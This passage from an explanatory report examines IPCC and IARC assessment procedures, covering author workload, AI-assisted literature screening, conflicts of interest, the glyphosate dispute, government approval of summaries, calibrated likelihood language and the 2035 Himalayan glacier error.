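Authors must answer every comment in writing, and they also have far more to read. Connors and her colleagues counted papers tagged "climate change" in the ten journals that the sixth report cited most, and put the growth between the fourth and sixth reports at more than 500%. They give 260% for review comments and 140% for the size of author teams. Comments rose from 30,000 to 78,000, so the 260% must mean the new number as a percentage of the old one. If the other percentages work the same way, papers multiplied about fivefold and teams grew by about 40%, so each author has roughly three and a half times as many papers to read.

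Appointing more people would help only up to a point. The trust fund would have to pay for more travel, suitable venues are scarce, and larger teams are harder to coordinate. In *The Reality of IPCC Authors in the 6th Assessment Cycle*, Day and Meadows (2026) report authors saying that pulling together a huge literature across a scattered team caused lost time and poor communication. The seventh report has 57 fewer authors and review editors than the sixth.

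Authors have suggested covering fewer topics, or updating only those where the science has changed. They could also rely more on large reviews that researchers organise outside the IPCC, which 72% of respondents had found useful. Either change would save more reading than a modest increase in staff would.

### Searching and screening with AI

Only 18% of the survey's respondents had done a systematic review, in which researchers search by a stated method and record why they kept or rejected each paper. The others relied more on what they knew and what colleagues recommended, which is quicker but can miss whole bodies of work.

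Software can make a systematic search practical. People first label a sample of abstracts as relevant or irrelevant, a model learns from the labels and sorts the rest, and people check how often it is wrong. In 2021, Max Callaghan and colleagues labelled a couple of thousand abstracts by hand and used this method to find about 100,000 studies of climate impacts, more than any chapter team could have read. In early 2022, before chatbots were in general use, authors in the Working Group I survey also proposed AI translation and software that groups similar review comments. Today's models can also summarise papers and compare their findings. At the Addis Ababa session in October 2026, governments discussed how the IPCC might use AI, according to Carbon Brief.

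One objection is that finding papers is the easier part of an assessment. Authors still have to decide which methods to trust and how confident to be when studies disagree, and they are named as responsible for the result. Language models also sometimes invent references or misstate findings. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the IPCC would still need people to check their output, because a single wrong date about glaciers once did the IPCC serious harm.

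Bias in the literature is harder to fix. Callaghan's team found that evidence of climate impacts was about twice as common for people in rich countries as for those in poor ones. A faster search of the same databases would reproduce this imbalance. Translation could help more, since only about eleven of the 13,500 works cited in the last Working Group I report were in a language other than English.

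Problems with access and confidentiality have already limited the use of tools much simpler than AI. In the sixth cycle, Working Group I did not use Google's online spreadsheets because of security concerns and because several authors could not open Google products. Pasting unpublished drafts into a commercial chatbot raises the same problems. AI could also add to authors' work, since reviewers can use it to write comments and authors would still have to reply to each one.

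I think there is a strong case for machine screening only in listing the papers to read, provided the assessment body publishes the method and checks a sample by hand.

### The authors' open letter

On 19 October 2026, three days after the Addis Ababa session broke up, authors working on the seventh report published an open letter. *We will keep working* (Schleussner, 2026) archives the letter and its signatories. The letter drew wider press coverage in November, and by 1 December more than 250 scientists had signed it, a number equal to well over a third of the report's authors and review editors.

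In the letter, the signatories asked governments to "overcome their political differences" and let the authors deliver their reports. They promised to keep working and said the world should not go into the 2028 stocktake without the new assessment, according to AFP's *Scientists urge end to impasse over UN climate reports* (2026). This put them on one side of the dispute over dates. Their position is understandable, since delay would prolong their unpaid work, but it gives governments that want a later date a reason to question the authors' neutrality.

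Zita Sebesvari, a lead author who signed, told AFP that she would normally have bought tickets by then for her group's April meeting in Australia, but did not know whether it would happen. Late confirmation is hardest on colleagues from developing countries, who need more time to get visas. The partial budget that governments agreed that week did not necessarily settle the matter. A long dispute between governments can therefore narrow the range of authors who attend a meeting, even if nobody resigns.

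### Two ways to handle a conflict of interest

The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its authors until 2011, a year after the InterAcademy Council criticised the omission. IARC already had detailed rules. Both bodies ask experts to declare their interests, but they differ in what they publish and in how they treat experts who have a conflict.

| | IPCC | IARC Monographs |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks an author's declaration | The working group's bureau | IARC's staff |
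| What outsiders can see | Names and employers; the declarations stay confidential | Names and employers before the meeting; relevant interests in the published volume |
| An expert with a conflict | Must resolve it or stay out, with rare exceptions that the IPCC makes public | May attend as an "invited specialist" |
| Role in the conclusions | Full, once appointed | None for invited specialists |

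The IPCC defines a conflict of interest as a current professional, financial or other interest that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. Owning part of a carbon-trading firm would probably count as a conflict, but having argued for a carbon tax for twenty years would not, because the definition excludes opinions.

Confidentiality may encourage people to declare more, and it keeps their finances private. But outsiders then have to trust the bureau, which also picked the authors. The IPCC says it put all 664 appointments for the seventh report through the process. One of those authors works for the oil company Saudi Aramco. There could be a good reason to include an oil engineer, who may know more than most academics about storing carbon underground. The public can see the employer but not how the bureau weighed the interest or whether it set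 any limits.

An earlier dispute arose even though the author's employer had been published. In May 2011 the IPCC announced its report on renewable energy by claiming that renewables could meet close to 80% of the world's energy needs by 2050. The figure came from the most optimistic of the four scenarios that the report examined closely. Sven Teske, a Greenpeace campaigner, had led the study behind that scenario and was also a lead author of the chapter that assessed it. The study had been peer reviewed and the chapter had other authors, but critics reasonably asked why he was assessing his own work. The problem extends well beyond campaigners and companies, because the IPCC picks leading researchers, whose papers are often the ones a chapter has to judge.

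IARC's invited specialists have relevant knowledge but also a conflict of interest. They can answer questions and join discussions, but they may not chair a meeting, draft text about cancer data or take part in the final classification. Companies can also send observers, who have no say in the result. These rules suit a group of about twenty people in one room and would be harder to enforce for a chapter that authors in a dozen countries write over several years.

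### The glyphosate dispute

IARC's rules faced their hardest test after March 2015, when a working group of 17 experts classified glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, as probably carcinogenic. The group found "limited" evidence in people, meaning a link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, was credible but chance or bias could explain it. It also found "sufficient" evidence in laboratory animals and strong evidence that glyphosate can damage DNA. Thousands of people with cancer then sued Monsanto, so a great deal of money depended on the classification.

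Much of the criticism concerned Christopher Portier, a retired US government scientist who attended as an invited specialist because he worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund. Within weeks of the meeting he signed a contract with a law firm that was preparing cases against Monsanto, and he later campaigned against European regulators' more favourable view of glyphosate. IARC replied that he had not drafted the evaluation or taken part in the classification. Monsanto's observer, the epidemiologist Tom Sorahan, had told the company soon after the meeting that it followed IARC's guidelines. The rule worked as intended, but it applied only to interests that existed by the time of the meeting. IARC could ask participants not to take paid work in related lawsuits for a year or two afterwards, which would cover cases like this one.

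The more serious charge was scientific rather than financial, and involved the group's chair, Aaron Blair. Reuters reported in 2017 that Blair had known of unpublished results from a large study of American farmers and pesticide workers, which showed no link between glyphosate and lymphoma. He agreed under oath that they would have made the human evidence look weaker. IARC answered that its groups use only published or publicly available findings, so that anyone can check them. The rule is sensible, since without it a company could supply favourable results that nobody else had seen, but here it excluded the best human data. The study came out in November 2017, covered some 54,000 people and again found no link with lymphoma.

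Earlier publication of the study might not have changed glyphosate's classification. Under the rules at the time, weaker human evidence would ordinarily have lowered it to "possibly carcinogenic", but strong evidence about how it acts in the body could have kept it at "probably carcinogenic". A later pooled analysis that included the new results still found about 40% more lymphoma among the most heavily exposed people. Once the study appeared, IARC would have done better to schedule a new evaluation than to defend the old one.

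Reuters also compared a draft of the chapter on animal studies with the final version and found that the group had removed several statements that glyphosate did not cause tumours. IARC said that drafts change in discussion, and that much of the deleted text had relied on a review co-written by a Monsanto scientist. It said the group could not fully examine the data behind that review. IARC would not release the full record of the deliberations, which protects frank discussion but prevents outsiders from confirming its explanation.

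Regulators reached the opposite conclusion. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) found in November 2015 that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people, and the US EPA said much the same in 2017. Defenders of both sides often explain the disagreement by saying that IARC assesses hazard, meaning whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while regulators usually assess risk, meaning how likely harm is at the doses people encounter. This explains part of the disagreement with the EPA, which concentrated on ordinary exposure through food, whereas IARC also considered farm workers. It does not explain the disagreement with EFSA, which also had to judge the hazard.

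Differences in evidence explain more of the disagreement between IARC and the EPA over glyphosate. Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist who has testified for people suing Monsanto, compared the studies of DNA damage that the two agencies used. The EPA relied mostly on unpublished tests commissioned by manufacturers, and 1% of those found damage. IARC relied mostly on published papers, and about 70% of those found damage. Many of the published studies tested complete weedkillers, which contain other chemicals besides glyphosate. Manufacturers' tests follow standard protocols, which makes them easier to compare, but the difference in results is large enough to raise the question of whether the sponsor affected them.

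The agencies also interpreted some of the same mouse experiments differently. IARC gave weight to tumours that became more common as the dose rose. EFSA compared each dosed group with the undosed mice, found no significant difference, and noted that the extra tumours appeared mainly at very high doses. Each group had about fifty animals and only a few tumours, so competent statisticians can disagree about the results without either side being corrupt.

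The regulators' reviews of glyphosate also had problems. In 2019, researchers working for members of the European Parliament found that German officials had copied much of their review of the published health studies from the manufacturers' application without making this clear. In 2022, a US appeals court held that the EPA had not adequately supported its finding on cancer, though the court did not rule that glyphosate causes cancer. The agency then withdrew the decision that contained the finding.

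## How drafts are reviewed and approved

An IARC working group can settle a classification in an eight-day closed meeting. Outside experts and governments each review an IPCC report twice. Governments and authors then agree on its summary line by line in a final session that usually takes a week. The authors have to answer every review comment, but they decide what to change in their chapters. They share decisions about the summary with governments, and most criticism of the IPCC's procedure concerns what governments do to the summary.

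### From outline to final draft

The special report on climate change and cities will probably be the first report of the seventh cycle to complete the sequence. Experts and officials drafted its outline at a scoping meeting in April 2024. Governments approved the outline in Sofia that summer, along with a budget and the dates below, which come from the IPCC's *Decisions adopted by the Panel*.

| Step | Planned dates | Who takes part |
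|---|---|---|
| First two authors' meetings | March and July 2025 | Authors |
| Review of the first draft | 17 October to 12 December 2025 | Outside experts |
| Third authors' meeting | January 2026 | Authors and review editors |
| Review of the second draft | 8 May to 3 July 2026 | Outside experts and governments |
| Fourth authors' meeting | August 2026 | Authors and review editors |
| Final draft, with comments on the summary | 11 December 2026 to 5 February 2027 | Governments |
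| Approval session | 15 to 19 March 2027 | Governments and authors |

Governments argue over wording as early as the outline, which is little more than a list of chapter titles and topics. In *Governmental Approval*, a chapter based partly on observing IPCC plenaries from 2014 to 2022, De Pryck reports that some delegations have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" at this stage. Oil-producing countries wanted to draw attention away from the main causes of warming.

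IPCC authors first write a rough version with many gaps and comment on one another's chapters before any outsider sees the text. The first complete draft then goes to outside experts. Governments receive a copy for information but do not comment until the second draft. Under the procedures in IPCC (2013), governments must get at least eight weeks to comment, and each sends one combined set of comments. The IPCC keeps the drafts confidential until the report is finished, then publishes them with all the comments and the authors' replies.

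Governments endorse different parts of a report in different ways. They *approve* a summary for policymakers by agreeing on every line. They *adopt* the longer text of a synthesis report section by section. They only *accept* the chapters of a working group report, which means they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not negotiated the text. The cover of a working group report must state that governments have not approved it in detail.

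### Comments per author

The fourth report, written by about 450 lead authors, drew more than 90,000 comments, according to the InterAcademy Council. For the sixth report, the counts Edwards (2022) gives in *Peer Review* for the three working groups add up to almost 200,000 comments.

| Report | Comments | Authors | Comments per author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth report, all groups | Over 90,000 | About 450 | 200 |
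| Sixth report, Working Group I | 78,007 | 198 | 394 |
| Sixth report, Working Group II | 62,418 | 270, with review editors | 231 |
| Sixth report, Working Group III | 59,212 | 199 | 298 |
| Sixth report, all groups | 199,637 | 667 | 299 |

Across all three groups, the burden on each author therefore grew by about half between the two reports. The figure for Working Group II is a little low because its 270 people include review editors, who do not answer comments. But Climate Service Center Germany's *IPCC AR6 made easy* reports only 56,641 comments for that group, or 210 per person. If an author needs 15 minutes to consider and answer a comment, 394 comments take almost 100 hours. The 15 minutes is a guess, and a comment that cites five unfamiliar papers can take a day.

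Most of the comments on the Working Group I report were on its second draft. An IPCC infographic shows 23,462 comments on the first draft, 51,387 on the second and 3,158 in the final government round. They came from 1,891 experts and 47 governments, so about three-quarters of the IPCC's member governments sent no written comments. Some of those governments may have first raised concerns at the approval session.

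Reviewers spread their attention unevenly. In the IPCC's fourth report, the Working Group II chapter on observed changes drew 2,767 comments and the one on small islands 1,023. A report can receive many comments overall without someone with the right knowledge checking every page. Reviewers missed much of what was wrong with the passage on Himalayan glaciers, and the authors did not act properly on the warnings they did receive.

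Edwards, a historian of climate science who was a lead author on the Working Group I report, thinks the review greatly improved it. Almost anyone who claims relevant expertise can take part. Some of the most active reviewers of his chapter had no scientific affiliation and had published nothing but blog posts, yet they occasionally found significant errors. The main difficulty was timing, because the authors kept revising during the four months or so that staff took to prepare the first draft, send it out for eight weeks and compile the responses. As a result, many comments referred to text that no longer existed.

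In 2010 the InterAcademy Council suggested that authors need not reply in writing to purely editorial comments. The US National Research Council had already gone further by asking its authors for written replies only on the main issues and on substantive comments they rejected. More than a decade later, lead authors surveyed by Connors and colleagues were still asking not to have to answer editorial comments. They also wanted an online system to replace the spreadsheets, which several people edited separately and someone then had to merge. Other authors defended the duty to reply to everyone, saying it keeps the process open.

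Review works better for correcting facts than for changing how authors frame a question. Many reviewers of the 1.5 °C report objected that it treated burning plants for energy and burying the carbon dioxide as workable on a huge scale, but the framing remained. Edwards cites research showing that authors deflected some of this criticism by replying that the IPCC must not prescribe policy. He admits he sometimes gave the same reply.

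### What review editors can and cannot force

In 1999 the IPCC created the post of review editor to oversee the review process, following a dispute over its second report. At a session in Madrid in November 1995, governments and authors argued at length over the finding of a "discernible human influence on global climate", which Saudi Arabia and some other oil producers tried to soften. After the session, Ben Santer, who led the chapter behind the finding, revised the chapter to match the agreed wording. The physicist Frederick Seitz and others then accused the IPCC of corrupting peer review. Edwards calls the charge demonstrably untrue, since governments had agreed to the changes, but the rules did not clearly specify how a review should end.

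Each chapter has two to four review editors. They can insist that authors properly consider every substantive comment, and they attend the meetings where authors discuss the comments. If experts still disagree on an important scientific point, the editors must ensure that an annex describes the disagreement. They also report in writing to the governments' session. They cannot rewrite a paragraph or order the authors to do so, and nothing in the procedures allows them to hold back a chapter. The lead authors remain responsible for the final text.

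Review editors have often not used their powers. Almost everyone the InterAcademy Council consulted wanted them to be stronger, and the council found that they did not always demand a reason when authors rejected a comment. Edwards's chapter had three review editors, one exceptionally diligent and the other two less so. The chapter ran to 100,000 words and drew thousands of comments, and the review editors had other jobs. The technical support unit eventually went back through the comments and made chapter teams answer the ones they had missed.

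The Council also questioned the review editors' independence. The co-chairs, who are responsible for finishing a report, also help choose its review editors. An editor who delayed a chapter would be causing trouble for people who had helped choose them.

### Likely, very likely, virtually certain

Reviewers and governments often argue over a single word because the IPCC gives certain words fixed meanings. This *calibrated language* has two scales. Authors rate their *confidence* in a finding on five levels, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. They use a *likelihood* term when they can estimate the probability of an outcome.

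| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely", and authors are supposed to choose the strongest term they can justify. Sometimes they can base that choice on a statistical estimate, but often they have to judge as a group how much weight to give a mixed set of studies.

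In the fourth report, the confidence levels had odds attached as well ("high" meant about eight chances in ten), and each working group preferred a different scale. The InterAcademy Council thought having two numerical scales was redundant. It pointed out that one could have very high confidence that rolling two sixes is extremely unlikely, but it would be simpler to call the roll extremely unlikely. Since the fifth report, confidence levels have had no numbers.

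Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, tested whether readers understand the likelihood terms as the IPCC intends. About 220 students and other members of an American university community read sentences from the 2007 report and gave a number for each term. Their numbers differed significantly from the IPCC's, even when they had its table in front of them. A second study by Budescu and colleagues found the same in a nationally representative sample of Americans.

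*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) describes the largest test, which had about 11,000 volunteers in 24 countries and 17 languages. Each person read eight sentences from the IPCC and gave their best, lowest and highest estimates of the probability intended. The researchers randomly divided the volunteers into two groups (Budescu, 2016). One group saw the sentences as the IPCC had printed them, together with its table, while the other saw the range beside each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

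When the sentence didn't include the numbers, only a small minority of readers took "very likely" to mean more than 90%. Most put it at around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Readers also interpreted the other terms as closer to 50%, so "very unlikely" events seemed more probable than intended. Printing the range beside the word doubled the share of correct interpretations for the most extreme terms. Culture may also matter. *Lost in translation* found that Chinese readers departed much further from the official meanings than British readers did, and varied more among themselves.

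Random mistakes explain part of the shift towards 50%. A reader who misjudges "over 90%" can guess up to ten points too high but up to ninety too low, so such mistakes would lower the average. But most readers answered 70%, which is too low for random mistakes to be the whole explanation. The volunteers were members of the public, and officials who work with IPCC reports may know the scale better. Even so, ministers, journalists and voters see these sentences, and adding a number in brackets takes almost no effort. The summaries of the sixth report still had most of the ranges in a footnote.

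### How a line gets approved

At an approval session, delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, facing the authors and bureau members at the podium. The chair opens a sentence for discussion while a screen displays the text with every proposed change marked. Delegates ask for a clearer phrase or a caveat, or complain that a sentence is unbalanced or tells governments what to do. The authors reply and may suggest new wording. When nobody asks to speak, the sentence is agreed.

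If a few delegations remain unhappy, they meet the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the room or in a corridor. A larger dispute goes to a contact group, which meets in a separate room and is led by two delegates, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. These groups can meet for days, and more of them form towards the end of the week.

De Pryck finds that a few countries do most of the talking. Sessions often end with an all-night meeting, which favours governments that can send enough people to work in shifts. The InterAcademy Council warned that large delegations and people with unusual stamina could have the most influence. It also noted that authors who work for a government may be in the awkward position of having to contradict their own country's delegate in front of everyone.

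Authors can refuse any wording that does not fit their chapters. Governments could in theory overrule them, but De Pryck says that doing so would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. Arthur Petersen, a Dutch delegate at the 2007 session on climate science, describes such a refusal in the volume edited by De Pryck and Hulme. The highest model projection of sea-level rise by 2100 was 59 centimetres, which left out any faster melting of Greenland and Antarctica. Petersen asked the authors for an upper limit that allowed for it. They refused because they did not think the science supported a figure, but they offered a sentence explaining that they could not give an upper limit, and he accepted it.

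Authors cannot force a sentence through. If the two sides find no wording they can both accept, the rules allow a footnote recording that some governments disagree. Governments dislike being named there and usually ask for their reservations to go into the minutes instead. The other option is to delete the sentence, which is always tempting in late-night sessions because it ends the argument and offends no delegation.

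As a last resort, authors can walk out. The philosopher John Broome recalled that governments nearly cut a paragraph on climate justice from the 2014 synthesis report. When the authors threatened to resign, the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides agreed on a text the next day. Such a threat will not work often, though, and authors must be willing to lose several years' work over one paragraph.

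### The 2014 mitigation summary

The best-known deletions came in Berlin in April 2014, when governments approved the fifth report's summary on mitigation. One deleted graph grouped countries by income and showed that greenhouse gas emissions had grown fastest in upper-middle-income countries, which include China.

The grouping mattered because governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. The 1992 climate convention had given developed countries heavier duties than developing ones. Sorting countries by income instead suggested that some developing countries might reasonably be asked to do more. Several developing countries objected, others wanted to keep the material, and no compromise satisfied both sides. The graph was removed from the summary, along with text that used the same groups.

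The section on international cooperation also shrank. Robert Stavins, an economist who had led the chapter behind it, wrote afterwards that a contact group had removed almost three-quarters of the text, because any passage that made a single government uncomfortable had to go. The cuts included the chapter's conclusion that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission targets for developed countries, had had limited effects on global emissions. The chapter gave three reasons: some countries never ratified the treaty, some missed their targets, and it covered only part of the world economy. The approved summary states only that the protocol "offers lessons" and lists the topics of those lessons, without saying whether the treaty worked.

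Governments did not alter the science in the chapters. Emissions by income group still appear there and in the technical summary, a longer digest that governments do not negotiate line by line. Even so, some authors complained that they had produced a summary *by* policymakers instead of one *for* them.

### Do governments weaken the findings?

The Berlin session is strong evidence that governments can remove findings they dislike, but it is only one session, and its subject was unusually close to an ongoing negotiation. On the physical science, governments have approved steadily firmer statements. In 1995 they called human influence on the climate "discernible". By 2013 they had agreed that it was "extremely likely" to be the main cause of recent warming, and in 2021 they called human-caused warming "unequivocal". Saudi Arabia and the United States often tried to stress uncertainty in the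 early years, so these statements passed despite some determined opposition.

Governments don't always tone a summary down. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency found that the 2007 summary on climate impacts emphasized harmful effects more than the chapters did, an approach governments had agreed to. I am most troubled by deletions of comparisons between countries, such as who emits most, whose policies failed and who owes what to whom. These deletions remove information that a government reading the summary could use to prepare for negotiations.

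Defenders of line-by-line approval make two replies. The first is that governments cannot later disown what they have approved. Pachauri, as chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of the fourth report. This argument has some merit, because approved summaries carry weight in climate negotiations. Campaigners have also used them as evidence in court, where a government would find it awkward to dispute a sentence its own delegates had accepted.

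But ownership has turned out to be weaker than Pachauri suggested, because a government can agree to every line of a summary and still refuse to be associated with the result. When governments approved the summary of the 1.5 °C report in 2018, the United States had the minutes record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Two months later, at that year's UN climate summit, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a text that would have "welcomed" the report. Neither action removed a finding from the summary.

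The second reply is that the chapters stand whatever happens to the summary. This was true in Berlin, with two qualifications. First, after an approval session, authors must change the chapters where necessary to match the summary, so wording negotiated for the summary can end up in the scientific text. They must list these changes in writing, which makes abuse easier to spot. Second, few people read the chapters. The summary of the last Working Group I report is 30 pages long, and most readers will miss a finding that remains only on page 1,400 of the full report.

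The InterAcademy Council suggested that governments approve the summary one section at a time and concentrate on its main messages, as they already do with the longer part of a synthesis report. That would save time and give delegates fewer chances to argue over wording. Governments have kept line-by-line approval. Some scholars would leave the most contentious questions, such as how to design a climate treaty, to a separate group outside the IPCC. That group could write more bluntly, but governments would be under no pressure to read its work.

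### Four other designs

Other bodies divide the work differently among authors, reviewers and governments. The table shows who comments on each body's drafts and who decides the final wording.

| Body | Who comments on drafts | Who settles the wording | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Almost any expert; governments | Authors for chapters; governments and authors for summaries | Drafts, comments and replies, after publication |
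| Ozone scientific panel | Invited experts | Authors and co-chairs | Reviewers' names |
| IARC Monographs | Members of the working group | The working group | Criteria, participants and published reasoning |
| UNSCEAR | National delegations | The committee of 31 countries | The finished report |
| US National Academies | Anonymous outside experts | The authoring committee, once the review is satisfied | Reviewers' names, after publication |

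The ozone panel's review process is the most like a scientific journal's. Invited experts comment on successive drafts, and authors and reviewers then meet for about a week to go through the chapters and agree on the executive summary. Governments discuss the finished report but cannot edit it. They have accepted this for a long time, which suggests that governments will act on a summary they did not negotiate, at least when a treaty already commits them to reviewing their controls. They probably would not have accepted it for climate change, where far more money is at stake.

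IARC relies on published criteria instead of a wide review. The experts in a working group criticise one another's drafts, first in small subgroups and then all together. They grade the evidence from people, from laboratory animals and from studies of how the substance acts in the body. The Preamble sets out how these grades determine the substance's class. For example, "sufficient" evidence in people puts a substance in the top class, while "limited" evidence in people with "sufficient" evidence in animals normally makes it "probably carcinogenic". An outsider can therefore check that the class follows from the grades. The grades depend on the judgement of about twenty people, and no independent reviewer examines them before IARC announces the result. The serious disagreements are about the grades, as the glyphosate case showed.

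At UNSCEAR, national delegations of radiation specialists review the consultants' drafts at each yearly session, often for several years before a study is ready. They examine the full scientific text, whereas delegates to the IPCC negotiate only the summary. Consultants cannot refuse a change, as IPCC authors can, because the report belongs to the committee. This arrangement has been workable with 31 delegations of specialists, though it might be dangerous in a body of 195 diplomats, and countries outside the committee have to trust its members.

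The US National Academies keep the sponsor furthest from the text. A government agency may pay for a study and agree on its questions, but it sees no drafts and gets the report only after the review. A Report Review Committee of about 30 academy members runs the review, with staff who do not work on the studies themselves. The reviewers are anonymous to the authors until publication. Outside monitors must be satisfied that the authors have answered the reviewers adequately before the report can come out, a power that IPCC review editors do not have.

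The InterAcademy Council used a similar procedure for its review of the IPCC, with twelve reviewers and two monitors. It considered recommending an independent review for the IPCC as well, but could not identify a scientific body with the standing and capacity for so large a job. Its alternative was a small group of experts reporting to the IPCC's executive committee.

Anonymity was also on the agenda when governments revised the IPCC's procedures in Kampala in 2011, but reviewers of the sixth report still had their names attached to their comments. Edwards suspects that chapter teams took more notice of well-known scientists as a result. An anonymous reviewer can criticise a senior colleague without fear, and the authors have to judge the comment on its merits. The drawback of the Academies' version is that the comments stay confidential, so readers learn who the reviewers were but not what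 they objected to. Anyone can look up all 78,007 comments on the IPCC's last climate science report and the authors' replies.

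## Errors, outside audits and the accuracy of past reports

Because the IPCC publishes reviewers' comments and authors' replies, outsiders can reconstruct how its best-known mistake got into print. The Working Group II volume of the 2007 report stated a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at its current rate, but no study supported that date. The scandal led to two outside audits in 2010, and nobody has checked an IPCC report as thoroughly since.

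### How 2350 became 2035

In 1996 the Russian glaciologist Vladimir Kotlyakov published a rough estimate that the total area of the world's glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350. Three years later the Indian glaciologist Syed Iqbal Hasnain wrote a report on Himalayan glaciers for an international commission on snow and ice. The report was never published and gives no date for the glaciers' disappearance.

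*Anatomy of IPCC's Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers and Year 2035* (Banerjee and Collins, 2010) traces the IPCC's paragraph to an April 1999 article in *Down to Earth*, an Indian environmental magazine. The article credited Hasnain's commission with a forecast that the Himalayan glaciers would very likely be gone by 2035. It also misquoted Kotlyakov, applying his worldwide figures to the Himalayas and changing 2350 to 2035. *New Scientist* printed the 2035 date the same year and attributed it to Hasnain, who denies giving it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Himalayan glaciers gone by 2035?*. The environmental group WWF repeated the claim in a 2005 report, for which it later apologised, according to Countercurrents.

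The IPCC chapter cited WWF, but its authors seem to have copied the magazine. The 500,000 figure does not appear in WWF's report, and the chapter's table of retreating glaciers matches the magazine's almost exactly, including an error. The Pindari Glacier retreated 2,840 metres between 1845 and 1966, or about 23 metres a year, which WWF reported correctly. The chapter and the magazine both give 135 metres a year, the result of dividing by 21 years instead of 121.

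Banerjee and Collins suspect that an author pasted the passage into working notes and lost the source, and that a colleague later added the WWF report because it covered the same subject. This is a guess, but The Independent also reported that the WWF reference was added only after reviewers had questioned the claim.

The section on Himalayan glaciers contradicted itself, so a careful reader could see the problem without checking sources. It correctly gave the glaciers' area as about three million hectares, or 30,000 square kilometres. A few lines later it described them as shrinking "from the present 500,000" to 100,000 square kilometres, and even the smaller figure was more than three times their real area. To vanish by 2035, they would have had to melt about 25 times as fast as they did between 1960 and 1999, according to the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency's *Assessing an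 IPCC assessment* (2010).

### The reviewers who objected

Six experts reviewed the section in the first draft, and none criticised the claim. Experts submitted twelve comments on the second draft and governments submitted four, and several of these should have kept the claim out of the report.

David Saltz, an ecologist at Ben Gurion University, noticed that the glaciers disappeared in one sentence but still covered 100,000 square kilometres in the next. "You just said it will disappear," he wrote. The authors replied, "Missed to clarify this one," and did not change the text. Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University pointed out that some large glaciers in the Karakoram range were growing, and named papers that reported this. The authors answered that they could not get hold of the papers, although Working Group I and another section of the same volume cited at least one of them.

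When Japan questioned how probable the melting was, the authors inserted the word "likely" before "shrink". They said in eight of their replies on this section that they had revised the text, but Banerjee and Collins found no change in five of those cases. The review editors were supposed to catch this but let it pass.

India's government came closest to getting the claim removed. In its comments on the draft summary for policymakers, it called the conclusion "very drastic" and asked the authors to either support it with a reference or delete it. The authors cut the box containing the claim from the summary, so governments never approved the date, but they left the paragraph in the chapter and part of it in the technical summary. The challenge to the summary evidently did not prompt anyone to check the claim in the other parts of the report.

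Georg Kaser, a glaciologist and lead author in the IPCC's Working Group I, says he also alerted the organisation in 2006, before publication. Hood (2010), writing for AFP, reported an expert's account of such a warning on the day the IPCC promised to investigate. Working Group I had written a well-sourced chapter on the world's glaciers, and its specialists could have corrected the paragraph quickly.

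### How the correction came about

In November 2009, scientists' discussion of a new study of the Himalayas led Graham Cogley, a Canadian geographer, to look up the chapter's sources, according to MIT Technology Review's *Climate change authority admits mistake* (2010). He found the magazine story and the 2350 estimate, and described both in a letter to *Science*. Glaciologists rebutted the claim at a conference in San Francisco that December, and the Texas climatologist John Nielsen-Gammon explained the error on his blog.

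RealClimate's *The IPCC is not infallible (shock!)* (2010), by a group of climate scientists, acknowledged on 19 January that the IPCC's claim about Himalayan glaciers was wrong and badly referenced. The next day the IPCC (2010) called the estimates "poorly substantiated" in a statement and regretted that authors had not followed the procedures, but it gave no corrected figure. Two weeks later the section was still available to download without a warning, and in late June the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency still listed the passage as needing a response.

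Himalayan glaciers are seriously threatened, but over a longer timescale. The Conversation's *Two-thirds of glacier ice in the Himalayas will be lost by 2100* describes a later projection of that loss if emissions continue as usual.

### The Dutch audit

On 28 January 2010 the Dutch parliament asked for an investigation of the glacier claim and of a second error in the 2007 report, which said that 55% of the Netherlands was below sea level. The true figure is 26%, and another 29% is at risk of flooding from rivers.

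The environment minister assigned the audit to the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, which had supplied the incorrect sentence in 2005 and had also hosted an IPCC support unit. The agency admitted its mistake in an annex, and the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences supervised the audit to guard against bias.

The auditors checked all 32 statements in the regional impacts table of the synthesis report's summary, four for each of eight regions. They traced each one through the technical summary and the chapter, and often to the original study. They counted a problem as an error only if it needed an erratum or a new assessment. An error was major if it significantly changed a figure on food, water, ecosystems, coasts or health. Separately, they criticised statements for weaknesses such as sweeping generalisation, unexplained judgement or a source nobody could find.

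| Finding | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Summary statements with an error | 1 of 32, minor | Africans facing extra water stress by 2020: 75–250 million should have been 90–220 million |
| Summary statements with other weaknesses | 7 of 32, three of them major | Falling livestock productivity across Latin America, based on cattle in two countries |
| New factual errors in the regional chapters, including the one above | 7, one of them major | A 50–60% fall in extreme winds off West Africa, reported as a fall in fishery productivity |
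| Wrong references | 4 | A survey of coral reefs cited from the wrong year |

The other 24 summary statements passed every test. The agency concluded that the summary conclusions were well founded and free of significant errors. Its director, Maarten Hajer, said the report was "not flawless but it is the best we have", according to Scientific American's *Few fishy facts found in climate report*. The IPCC said the audit confirmed its key conclusions (IISD, 2010).

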